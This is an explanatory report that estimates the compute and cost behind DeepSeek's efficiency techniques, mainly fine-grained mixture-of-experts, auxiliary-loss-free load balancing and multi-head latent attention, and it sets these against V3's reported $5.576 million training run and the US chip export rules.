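# Research compute behind DeepSeek's efficiency innovations

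## The reported training cost and what it leaves out

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and publishes them for anyone to download. On 26 December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as the leading American models of the time. The accompanying *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training at $5.576 million. American executives had cited costs of $100 million or more for their own models.

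Several methods helped DeepSeek train and run its models cheaply, four of which matter most here. Fine-grained mixture-of-experts divides a model into many small subnetworks and uses only a few at a time. Multi-head latent attention compresses a model's record of earlier text. FP8 training does most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and GRPO is a cheaper form of reinforcement learning. Finding such methods also takes compute, the work that AI chips do, because researchers have to train models with and without a change and compare the results. The reported training cost of $5.576 million does not include those experiments.

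### What the money paid for

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It predicts each token from the ones before it, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pre-training, the training program runs the model on an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters to make the correct next token more likely. Post-training follows and usually needs far less computing. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and they reward the better ones.

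V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, called the active parameters, for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. A shorter training stage then let the model take in up to 128,000 tokens of text at once. DeepSeek measures the compute for this training in GPU-hours, each equal to one AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) running for one hour.

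| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek measured the GPU hours but calculated the dollar figure from an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. It describes the chips as its own cluster, so the total estimates what renting them would have cost, not what the company paid. Interconnects' newsletter essay *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* gives a market price of $30,000 for the closely related H100. At that price, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million to buy.

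Right after giving the total, DeepSeek says that it covers only the official training of V3 and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers change or remove one part of a model to see what that part contributes. The table also has no line for training the model from DeepSeek's R1 series that served as V3's teacher. During post-training, DeepSeek used distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, to give V3 some of that model's reasoning ability.

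Some commentators suspected DeepSeek of understating even the GPU hours. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, examined this suspicion and found it implausible. The model's size and the amount of training data account for the reported hours, which are if anything high for a model of this design.

### The chips and the export rules

Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, became standard chips for training large models. A big training run spreads one model over many chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. The run's speed therefore depends on how fast each chip computes and how fast data moves between chips.

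American export rules of 7 October 2022 restricted sales of such chips to China. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, the rules covered a chip only if it both transferred data at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 when its trillions of operations per second were multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Nvidia responded by slowing the links. According to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, the A800 was an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600.

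The H800 was adapted from the H100 in the same way. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers about their hardware, gives the H800's link speed as 400 gigabytes per second, down from 900 on the H100. Nvidia also cut the chip's performance on 64-bit arithmetic, which matters little for language models. The H800's peak speed in the 16-bit format BF16 works out at about 988 trillion operations per second. Multiplying that by 16 bits gives a score near 15,800, more than three times the threshold, so the chip was legal only because its links were slower.

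This route closed a year later. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that the revised rules of 17 October 2023 dropped the link-speed condition. On 23 October the government told Nvidia that the new controls applied immediately to the A100, A800, H100 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). By then Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China, by SemiAnalysis's count.

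For DeepSeek, the H800 had nearly full computing power but slow connections to other chips, so the engineers designed V3 around that limit. They avoided tensor parallelism, which splits individual layers across chips and needs fast links, and they limited each token to subnetworks on at most four servers. The network they built could in theory have connected 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over two thousand.

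### Counting operations

An hour on an A100 and an hour on an H800 are different amounts of work, so GPU-hours from different clusters do not add up. A common unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a number. To estimate the FLOP in a training run, researchers use a rule from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the two passes that training makes over each token. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. The backward pass calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations, another 4. A conventional model uses every parameter for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, and only those count. An example from the European Commission's guidelines on AI models,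 as reported by PPC Land, fits this rule, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens giving 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

For V3, the rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is slightly low because the rule omits the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Zhao and colleagues count about 250 billion operations per token for sequences of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion under the rule. Their count brings the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 13 percent higher. Estimates of unpublished research are uncertain by much more than that.

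Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 9.6 billion GPU-seconds. Dividing the operations by that time gives an average speed of about 343 trillion operations per second for each H800. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. V3's utilization comes to 35 percent of the BF16 peak of 988 trillion operations per second. DeepSeek measured 39 percent, and the difference is mostly the attention work that the simple rule leaves out.

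Published utilization figures for V3 differ more than this, largely because analysts divide by different peak speeds. Epoch AI calculated 23 percent. Much of V3's training arithmetic used 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high, and Epoch AI used the 8-bit peak of a slower version of the H800 than the one DeepSeek describes. Using the 8-bit peak of DeepSeek's version lowers the figure to 17 percent without changing the number of operations or the hours.

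Another way to estimate total compute is to multiply GPU time by peak speed and utilization. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend assuming 30 percent utilization for a language model when the true value is unknown. For V3 this gives 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 14 percent below the direct count. The agreement is useful because many research papers give either the model and training data sizes or the GPU hours, but not both.

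V3's figures also allow a rough conversion from operations to dollars. Its pre-training achieved about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per H800 GPU-hour. A test run, a smaller training run that compares design choices, might use 1 billion active parameters and 170 billion tokens, which requires about 10²¹ FLOP. At V3's efficiency, that would take about 810 GPU-hours and cost $1,600. Small runs may use their chips less efficiently, but even at half V3's efficiency the run would cost little more than $3,000.

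### Three costs under one number

The V3 report drew modest public attention until DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is V3 with additional training in step-by-step reasoning, and DeepSeek later put the cost of that additional training at $294,000. On 27 January, Nvidia lost half a trillion dollars in market value. *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* (Lyons, 2025) gives the V3 cost table a key role in the panic. Investors compared the table's total with a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. They also compared it with a similar remark by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who added that models then in training would cost closer to $1 billion.

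Neither executive had said what those sums included. They may have covered staff, data and failed runs, as Lyons points out, while DeepSeek's figure covered one successful run. Amodei later said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that figure can be compared with DeepSeek's, the gap shrinks from nearly twentyfold to about fivefold.

Much of the confusion came from treating the final run, the published experiments and the whole research budget as one cost. The final run is the training run that produces the released model. Its cost is what a competent team would pay to repeat V3 if it already had the design, data and code. It is also the right figure for comparing the efficiency of finished models. Interconnects compares V3's GPU-hours with the 30.8 million that Meta used for Llama 3 405B, about eleven times as many. Reporting only the final run is normal.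 According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, compute usage commonly refers to training the final version. But a team that had to discover the design itself would learn little about its own costs from this figure.

The combined compute of the experiments in DeepSeek's papers shows how much was used to produce the evidence that a method works, and so whether a laboratory with few chips could have produced it too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) calculates such totals by adding up the training compute of every model in the paper that introduced a method. Barnett treats the result as a lower bound on what the researchers used, because failed and exploratory runs are seldom published. The total may still exceed what the discovery required, since researchers with less compute might have managed with smaller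 tests.

The number of operations is also an incomplete measure of what an experiment needs. Barnett separates total operations from hardware capacity, the combined speed of the chips available at one time. Testing a new way of dividing work among a thousand GPUs may take only a few training steps, and so very little total compute, but it still requires a thousand GPUs. This is true of some of DeepSeek's work on communication between chips, so a count in FLOP alone would greatly understate the resources that work needed.

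Research compute covers everything spent on developing models, including failed ideas and experiments that nobody wrote up, except the final training runs. It is the relevant quantity for estimating what it takes to keep making such discoveries. The V3 report gives no figure for it. Interconnects guesses that pre-training experiments for V3 used two to four times the reported compute, or 5.6 to 11 million GPU-hours. The guess is based on labs' common practice of testing ideas on many small models before committing to a big one. The essay's author had worked on Tülu 3, which fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle on a single post-training recipe.

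DeepSeek's description of its own practice broadly fits that pattern. Zhao and colleagues write that the team tested each technique extensively on small models, did little tuning at large scale, and then combined everything in one full run. This explains how the final run could be cheap and free of restarts. It also means that much of the cost of developing V3 came from earlier work, some of it published up to a year before the model.

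### From DeepSeekMoE to V4

The compute figures below come from applying the counting rule to the main pre-training runs. The V2 figures use the sizes in *The DeepSeek Series* (Mohanty, 2025), and the V4 figures use the sizes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Date | Model or paper | Main contribution | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | DeepSeekMoE | Fine-grained mixture-of-experts | – |
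| February 2024 | DeepSeekMath | GRPO | – |
| Mid-2024 | V2 | Multi-head latent attention | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| December 2024 | V3 | FP8 training of a very large model | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| January 2025 | R1 | Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning | Starts from V3 |
| Late 2025 | V3.2 | Sparse attention, which consults only selected earlier tokens | – |
| April 2026 | V4-Pro | Attention for texts of a million tokens | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
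| April 2026 | V4-Flash | Smaller version of V4-Pro | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek announced V4 on 24 April 2026, ForkLog reported. The new models keep the January 2024 mixture-of-experts design with minor changes but use a different attention design. DeepSeek still uses GRPO in post-training. V4-Pro used roughly three times as much pre-training compute as V3. V4-Flash used about a quarter less than V3, but its base model (the version before post-training) beat V3.2's on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's internal tests. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) followed in September, with a base model that performs on a par with V4-Pro's while using far fewer active parameters.

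## Fine-grained mixture-of-experts and its test runs

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design changes the feed-forward part. In a conventional or "dense" model, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model has many feed-forward networks, called experts, in each layer and sends each token through only a few of them. Adding experts therefore lets the model store more knowledge with almost no extra computation per token.

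### How a token reaches its experts

The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. A component called the router holds one vector for each expert. It multiplies the token's vector with each expert's vector to get one number per expert, then converts these numbers into positive scores that add up to 1. It keeps a fixed number of the highest scores, often two, sets the rest to zero, and sends the token only to the experts whose scores remain. The layer then multiplies each selected expert's output by its score and adds the results to the token's vector. Nobody decides in advance what each expert is for, because the router and the experts are trained together.

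Earlier designs typically had 8 or 16 experts in a layer, each the size of a standard feed-forward network, and used one or two per token. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng et al., 2024) describes two weaknesses of these designs. With so few experts, each has to cover very different kinds of text. Most tokens also need some of the same basic knowledge, so several experts learn it separately.

DeepSeek's first change was to split every expert into smaller ones and use proportionally more of them for each token. If each expert becomes four experts of a quarter the size, and each token passes through four times as many, the parameters and computation stay the same. But the number of possible combinations rises from 120, when choosing 2 of 16 experts, to 4,426,165,368, when choosing 8 of 64. The router can therefore match the experts to the token much more closely.

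The second change was to make a few experts permanent. Every token passes through these shared experts without any routing, and the layer uses correspondingly fewer of the others to keep the computation constant. Common knowledge can then collect in the shared experts, which leaves the routed ones free to specialize. The complete layer computes

h = u + Σⱼ Sⱼ(u) + Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(u)

where u is the token's vector before this step and h is the vector after it. The first sum adds the outputs of all the shared experts S. The second adds the outputs of the routed experts E, each multiplied by a weight g. The weight equals the router's score for the highest-scoring experts and zero for all the others, so the model never has to run those. Suppose the original design has N experts and uses K of them. After splitting each one into m parts and making Kₛ of the parts shared, mN − Kₛ routed experts remain,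 and each token uses mK − Kₛ of them. With 16 experts, 2 in use, a four-way split and 1 shared expert, that means 7 of 63.

V3 has 1 shared expert and 256 routed experts in each of 58 layers, and each token uses 8 of the routed ones. By Epoch AI's count, the routed experts hold 653 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek changed the function that scores experts for each token in V3 and, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, changed it again in V4.

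Small experts slow training in ways that an operation count does not show. Dai and colleagues stopped at quarter-size experts in their 16-billion-parameter model because very small ones use a chip less efficiently. When the experts sit on different chips, the cluster also has to send each token's vector to every expert that the token uses. Epoch AI calculated that if all this traffic in V3's training went over the slower network between servers, delivering the vectors during the forward pass would alone take 11 days. All the exchanges together could easily exceed the 55 days that pre-training lasted. DeepSeek avoided most of this delay by running communication and arithmetic at the same time and by keeping much of the traffic within servers.

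### Testing the design at rising scale

The first tests used models with about 2 billion parameters, of which 0.3 billion were active. Dai and colleagues trained each on 100 billion tokens and compared their loss on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. A dense model with 0.2 billion parameters reached 2.060. GShard, a mixture-of-experts design from Google researchers that uses two full-size experts per token, reached 1.867. DeepSeek's version reached 1.808 with the same total and active parameter counts as GShard.

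GShard needed experts 1.5 times as large to reach 1.808, which raised its total computation by about a third. Even a model that used all its parameters for every token, by running all 16 full-size experts, did only slightly better at this size, reaching 1.806 with nearly six times as much computation as DeepSeek's model.

The ablations tested the two changes separately. Adding one shared expert to GShard improved most benchmark scores, and splitting each expert into two and then four improved overall performance each time. The number of shared experts made little difference, with a loss of 1.808 for one, 1.806 for two and 1.811 for four. Dai and colleagues also switched off the shared expert in a trained model and used one more routed expert instead, which raised the loss to 2.414. They concluded that the shared expert is irreplaceable, but a model trained with a shared expert comes to depend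 on it, so this result is weak evidence about whether a model trained without one would be worse.

DeepSeek then trained a 16-billion-parameter model with 2.8 billion active parameters on 2 trillion tokens. Overall, it matched DeepSeek 7B, the company's dense model trained on the same data, with 40.5 percent of the computation. It did better on factual questions, scoring 64.8 against 59.7 on the TriviaQA benchmark, but worse on MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions, scoring 45.0 against 48.2. Dai and colleagues attribute the weakness to the new model's smaller number of attention parameters, 0.5 billion compared with 2.5 billion in the dense model.

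The largest test was a preliminary run that trained a 145-billion-parameter model, with 22.2 billion active parameters, on 245 billion tokens. Its loss was 1.876, compared with 1.905 for the dense DeepSeek 67B after the same number of tokens, and it used 28.5 percent as much computation. A variant with half as many active experts reached 1.888 with 18.2 percent of the dense model's computation. Both again trailed the dense model on MMLU. A GShard model of similar size did far worse, with a loss of 1.961 and an MMLU score of 26.3, barely above the 25 expected from guessing. But all the mixture-of-experts models in this comparison used the same training settings, which may have suited DeepSeek's design better than GShard's.

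The totals below come from applying the counting rule to each model in the paper. For small models where the paper lists only the experts' active parameters, the totals include an estimate for attention.

| Total parameters | Runs | Tokens per run | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 billion | 14 | 100 billion | 3.5 × 10²¹ |
| 13 to 20 billion | 3 | 100 billion | 4.3 × 10²¹ |
| 16 billion | 1 | 2 trillion | 3.4 × 10²² |
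| 137 to 145 billion | 3 | 245 billion | 8.2 × 10²² |
| Total | 21 | | 1.2 × 10²³ |

The sum is 1.24 × 10²³ FLOP before rounding, while Barnett's catalogue of such totals lists 1.19 × 10²³. The difference roughly equals the compute in the second row, which covers a comparison that Dai and colleagues report mainly in an appendix. At V3's efficiency, the whole program would take about 100,000 H800 GPU-hours and cost $200,000. The actual runs probably took longer, since DeepSeek used A100s as well as H800s.

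Most of the money went into confirming the design at scale, with the three largest runs accounting for two-thirds of the total. The 14 smallest runs, which include every ablation, would cost less than $6,000 at the same rate. The 16-billion-parameter run was both a test and a final run, because it produced a model that DeepSeek released.

Neither total includes the two dense baselines, DeepSeek 7B and 67B, which DeepSeek had trained for a separate project. The 67B result probably comes from an early stage of that model's training. A laboratory without such models would have to train its own for the same comparison, which would add 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP and bring the total to 3.1 × 10²³. The dense models would then take more compute than the new ones.

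### Keeping the experts equally busy

The routing procedure does not itself spread tokens evenly across experts. An expert that receives more tokens early in training improves faster and can then attract still more, until the router sends nearly all tokens to a few experts. The rarely used experts then get too little training signal and the heavily used ones become bottlenecks, according to *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026). In a large cluster, the other chips have to wait for whichever chip holds the most heavily used experts.

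The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use that the training program adds to the prediction loss. To calculate it, the program multiplies each expert's share of the tokens by that expert's average score, adds up the products, and multiplies the total by a chosen strength. V2 used three such penalties, which Mohanty lists as expert balance, device balance and communication. The strength is hard to choose because a weak penalty leaves the load uneven, while a strong one pushes the router toward experts less suited to the token.

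Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, replaced the penalty with an adjustable number for each expert, called its bias, which starts at zero. The router adds the bias to the expert's score when it picks the experts for a token. After every training batch, the program lowers the bias by 0.001 if the expert received more tokens than average and raises it by the same amount if the expert received fewer. The bias affects only which experts the router picks. The layer still weights their outputs by the original scores, so the bias does not enter the calculation that trains the model.

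The bias depends on past batches because using the current text would reveal the tokens the model is learning to predict. In an earlier method, Expert Choice, each expert picks its own tokens. This balances the load perfectly, but whether an expert picks a token then depends partly on later tokens. Wang and colleagues calculate that a model with 9 layers and 16 experts could leak more than 50 bits per token this way, enough to identify the next token. When they had experts choose from short stretches of 512 tokens, the loss fell abnormally by about 10 percent, which is consistent with such a leak.

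In the main tests, the bias method improved balance much more than the penalty did, and improved prediction slightly. The busiest expert in a 1-billion-parameter model received on average 72 percent more tokens than an even share with the penalty, and 4 percent more with the bias. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 9.56 to 9.50. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the excess load fell from 52 percent to 4 percent, and perplexity from 7.97 to 7.92.

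The paper's layer dimensions imply about 0.2 billion active parameters for the smaller model and a little over 0.4 billion for the larger. Wang and colleagues trained the smaller one about 18 times, on 100 billion tokens each, to compare penalty strengths, update speeds, update rules and score functions. They trained the larger one twice, on 200 billion tokens each, and ran about four tests of Expert Choice on a 2-billion-parameter model. These runs total about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, uncertain by perhaps a fifth because some graphs do not make the number of runs clear. Barnett gives 2.76 × 10²¹. The catalogue lists the same figure for a 2019 paper on removing duplicate lines from web text, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

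The comparisons DeepSeek later published in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* took 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP in total, more than forty times as much compute as the original paper. DeepSeek trained two pairs of models, with one model in each pair using penalties and the other using biases. The smaller models had 2.4 billion active parameters and used 1.33 trillion training tokens each, which took 3.8 × 10²² FLOP for the pair. The larger models had 20.9 billion active parameters and used 578 billion tokens each, which took 1.45 × 10²³ FLOP for the pair.

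Barnett's entry omits these four runs, but the catalogue includes the matching pairs for multi-token prediction at 1.74 × 10²³ FLOP, the same figure the counting rule gives. In multi-token prediction, the model also learns to predict the token after the next one. Including the load-balancing pairs as well brings the published experiments for DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design to 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 1.2 × 10²³ in the catalogue. The higher total is about 9 percent of V3's pre-training compute, or roughly $500,000 at V3's efficiency.

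The large pairs confirmed that the bias method had a small advantage. In the larger models, it lowered prediction error on the Pile from 0.656 to 0.652 bits per byte. It also raised scores on most benchmarks. The score on GSM8K, a set of math problems, rose from 70.7 to 74.5, although MMLU fell from 68.3 to 67.2. DeepSeek trained only one model of each kind at each size, so differences on single benchmarks could be due to chance.

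A further test in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' explanation for the improvement, which was that the penalty interferes with learning to predict text. The standard penalty also pushes for an even load within each sequence, whereas the bias method balances the load only over a whole batch. DeepSeek therefore tried a penalty that works on whole batches. In 1-billion-parameter models, the loss was 2.258 with the standard penalty and 2.253 with either the batch-wide penalty or the bias. Models with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern. So most of the gain seems to come from allowing an uneven load within a sequence, which lets experts specialize in, say, computer code. V3 was still trained with a very weak auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a sequence.

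### The saving over dense models

The DeepSeekMoE paper's figures imply that the 16-billion-parameter model cut computation by a factor of about 2.5 and the 145-billion-parameter model by about 3.5. The variant with half the active experts cut it by a factor of 5.5. These factors come from comparisons with models that had roughly similar benchmark scores, and they would be smaller if the comparison relied mainly on multiple-choice exams. They also cover the whole saving from mixture-of-experts. DeepSeek's two changes contributed only a modest part of that saving in the small tests, where GShard needed a third more computation to catch up.

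In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group, another Chinese company, measured the saving more systematically. They trained over 300 models and calculated how many times more compute a dense model needs to reach the same loss as a mixture-of-experts model, a ratio also known as the compute-equivalent gain. The gain depended most on the share of experts in use, increasing as that share fell, and it also rose with total training compute. As a test, they trained a model with 0.85 billion active and 17.5 billion total parameters on 1 trillion tokens. It slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same data, a compute saving of more than seven times.

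This helps explain why V3 could need less compute for its quality than the 2024 tests suggest. DeepSeek's early models used about 12 percent of their experts for each token, counting the shared ones, while V3 uses 3.5 percent. Tian and colleagues' formula predicts a more than sevenfold efficiency gain for a model that uses 3.1 percent, at a training compute of 10²² FLOP. But their largest models had 28 billion parameters, so applying the formula to V3 requires a large extrapolation.

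*Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel et al., 2026) varied the number and size of experts separately in more than 2,000 training runs. Performance kept improving with more experts, even when the model had 128 times as many expert parameters as it used for a token. The best expert size depended almost entirely on the number of active parameters. It was between a quarter and half the size of a standard feed-forward network for models with 50 million active parameters, and an eighth or less for models with 300 million. By that measure, the quarter-size experts in DeepSeek's first tests were somewhat too large. Splitting a dense network into small pieces and running all of them made it worse, so small experts help only when the model can choose among them.

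Experts can also be too small. Tian and colleagues define granularity as twice the length of a token's vector divided by the internal width of an expert, and found the best results between 8 and 12. V3's dimensions give 2 × 7,168 ÷ 2,048, or 7, just below that range. *MoE-ViE* (2026) reports that smaller experts steadily improved a vision model, but that the gains leveled off below a quarter of the standard width. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also found that using 8 of 128 small experts worked better than 4 of 64 larger ones. For bigger language models, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites research that extended fine-grained experts past 50 billion parameters and found they could match or beat dense models at equal or lower active compute.

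Load balancing made little difference in Li and colleagues' experiments as long as the settings were reasonable. Only some combinations hurt, such as a fast-moving bias with 512 or more experts. This agrees with the small improvements in DeepSeek's own comparisons and suggests that the method's main value is keeping a large cluster evenly busy.

Shared experts have held up least well. Li and colleagues found that adding one left performance unchanged or made it worse in every configuration they tried, and Tian and colleagues found only a secondary effect. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) reports that sharing half the active capacity reduced the error from 0.0297 to 0.0228. But that experiment trained small networks to imitate a single layer of a 70-million-parameter model, which is weaker evidence than training whole language models. Li and colleagues' models had at most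 300 million active parameters, so a benefit at V3's size remains possible. DeepSeek itself has reduced shared experts from a quarter of the experts each token uses in its 16-billion-parameter model to a ninth in V3.

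## Multi-head latent attention and its test runs

Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced with V2, changes the attention part of each layer but not the feed-forward part. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek uses MLA to make inference (running the finished model) efficient and mixture-of-experts to make training cheap.

### Attention and the key-value cache

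An attention layer calculates a query, a key and a value vector from each token's vector. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of every token so far, which gives one score per token. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, then adds up the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight. This brings information from the most relevant earlier tokens into the current token's vector. The layer does this in many parallel units called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. V3 has 128 heads in every layer.

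A model writes one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. These do not change, so the program stores them in a key-value cache in memory instead of recalculating them. The cache grows with every token, and each conversation needs its own. A few very long documents, or many ordinary users, can fill a chip's memory while most of its computing power sits idle.

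The chip must also read the whole cache again for every token it generates. According to McCormick (2025), an H100 can perform 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second but can move only 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its main memory. It could do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Standard attention performs only about one operation per byte, because each stored number takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition. Serving many users together does not help, because each has a separate cache. Zhao and colleagues add that models' memory needs have been growing by more than 1,000 percent a year, while fast memory capacity has grown by less than 50 percent.

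Earlier designs shrank the cache by making attention heads share keys and values. In multi-query attention, all the heads in a layer share one set. Grouped-query attention (GQA) is a compromise in which each group of heads has its own set, often with eight groups per layer. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 405B use GQA. Other methods store the cache in fewer bits. Some keep only the most recent tokens, which makes the model worse at handling long texts.

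### From token to latent vector and back

MLA gives every head its own keys and values but does not store them. For each token it stores one short vector, the latent vector, from which the keys and values of all the heads can be rebuilt:

c = W_D h

kᵢ = W_Kᵢ c

vᵢ = W_Vᵢ c

Here h is the token's vector, which has 7,168 numbers in V3, and c is the latent vector, which has 512. The matrix W_D compresses h into c. For each head i, the matrices W_Kᵢ and W_Vᵢ expand c into a key and a value of 128 numbers each. The keys and values for all 128 heads total 32,768 numbers, all computed from the 512 in c. Training adjusts all these matrices together, so c comes to hold the information most useful to the heads.

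Attention also needs to know the order of the tokens. V3 uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. MLA applies it to a separate small key:

r = RoPE(W_R h)

This position key has 64 numbers, and all the heads share it. Each head's query likewise has a content part qᵢ and a position part pᵢ. The output of head i for the current token is then

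oᵢ = Σⱼ softmaxⱼ[(qᵢ · kᵢⱼ + pᵢ · rⱼ) / √192] vᵢⱼ

where j runs over all tokens up to the current one, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights adding up to 1. The number 192 is the combined length of the two keys, 128 plus 64. A final matrix merges the outputs of all the heads into one vector. MLA compresses the queries too, to 1,536 numbers, but this saves memory only during training, because nothing needs to store old queries.

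Rebuilding every key and value for each new token would waste much of the benefit. The program can avoid it by regrouping the multiplication:

qᵢ · (W_Kᵢ c) = (W_Kᵢᵀ qᵢ) · c

The model transforms the query once, then compares the result directly with the stored latent vectors. Similarly, for the values, it takes the weighted sum of the latent vectors and then expands only that sum. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure in detail. The position key is separate because, if RoPE rotated the rebuilt keys, a different rotation for each earlier token would come between the query and W_Kᵢ, and a single transformed query would no longer work for all of them.

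In this form, all 128 heads read the same 576 numbers per token. By McCormick's count, standard attention with as many heads would read about 16,000 for the keys alone, but MLA needs roughly four times as many operations. With V3's dimensions, the factor is 4.25, and MLA performs about 240 operations per byte read, close to the 295 an H100 can perform in the time it takes to read a byte. MLA thus uses the chip's spare arithmetic capacity to reduce memory traffic, which is the bottleneck.

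### The size of the saving

V3 stores one latent vector and one position key per token in each of its 61 layers. In BF16, each number takes 2 bytes:

61 × (512 + 64) × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token

The table compares this with Zhao and colleagues' figures for two models that use GQA. The last row is a calculation for a hypothetical V3 with standard attention and the same 128 heads.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
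|---|---|---|
| V3 with MLA | 70 KB | 9 GB |
| Qwen2.5 72B with GQA | 328 KB | 42 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B with GQA | 516 KB | 66 GB |
| V3 with standard attention | 4.0 MB | 512 GB |

At the H100's memory speed, reading 9 GB takes about 3 milliseconds and reading 66 GB takes about 20, and the chip must repeat the read for every token it generates. MLA accounts for only part of the sevenfold gap between V3 and Llama, because Llama also has about twice as many layers. If V3 used GQA with eight groups, it would need 250 KB per token, 3.6 times as much as with MLA.

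MLA does little to explain V3's low training cost. In pre-training, the model processes whole passages at once, so it doesn't need a cache carried over from one token to the next. MLA also changes the number of attention parameters, but not by much. V3's settings imply that attention accounts for 11.4 billion of its 37 billion active parameters, compared with 15.2 billion if it used GQA with 128 heads and eight groups. MLA's longer keys offset part of that saving because comparing tokens requires more computation. Overall, MLA reduces V3's training computation by about 7 percent compared with that GQA design, but increases it by about 5 percent compared with standard attention with 56 heads, a more usual number for a model of V3's width. Both effects are tiny compared with the saving from mixture-of-experts.

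Reinforcement learning is the main exception, because anything that makes generating answers cheaper also makes the training cheaper. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) makes a similar point, describing slow attention on long sequences as an obstacle to post-training as well as deployment.

### What the V2 comparisons cost

DeepSeek tested attention designs in two sets of runs, described in an appendix to its V2 paper. The first set used dense models with about 7 billion parameters to compare standard attention with the older designs that share keys and values, including GQA. The second compared MLA with standard attention in a small and a large mixture-of-experts model. Raschka, who writes explanations of model designs, summarizes the results as showing that GQA did worse than standard attention, while MLA did much better than GQA and could slightly outperform standard attention.

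If MLA loses no quality, it offers a better tradeoff than GQA, which shrinks the cache but weakens performance. However, the evidence for MLA over GQA was indirect, because the two sets of runs used different kinds of model and standard attention was the only design tested in both.

Barnett estimates that MLA's experiments used 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP, about 5 percent of V3's pre-training compute. At V3's efficiency, that would take about 126,000 H800 GPU-hours and cost $250,000. The estimate is about 80 times Barnett's figure for the paper that introduced GQA.

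The catalogue does not list the runs behind this total, so it does not show whether the dense models are included. The size of the total suggests that they are not. DeepSeek's four multi-token prediction runs for V3, also a small pair and a large pair, took 1.74 × 10²³ FLOP. If the MLA pairs were of similar size, they alone would account for the whole estimate.

A dense model with 7 billion parameters takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP for every trillion training tokens, so adding the dense runs would double the estimate if they used about 3.7 trillion tokens in total. A reasonable range for MLA's published experiments is 1.6 to 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly $250,000 to $500,000 at V3's efficiency. Even the upper end is less than a tenth of V3's pre-training compute.

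### Results from other laboratories

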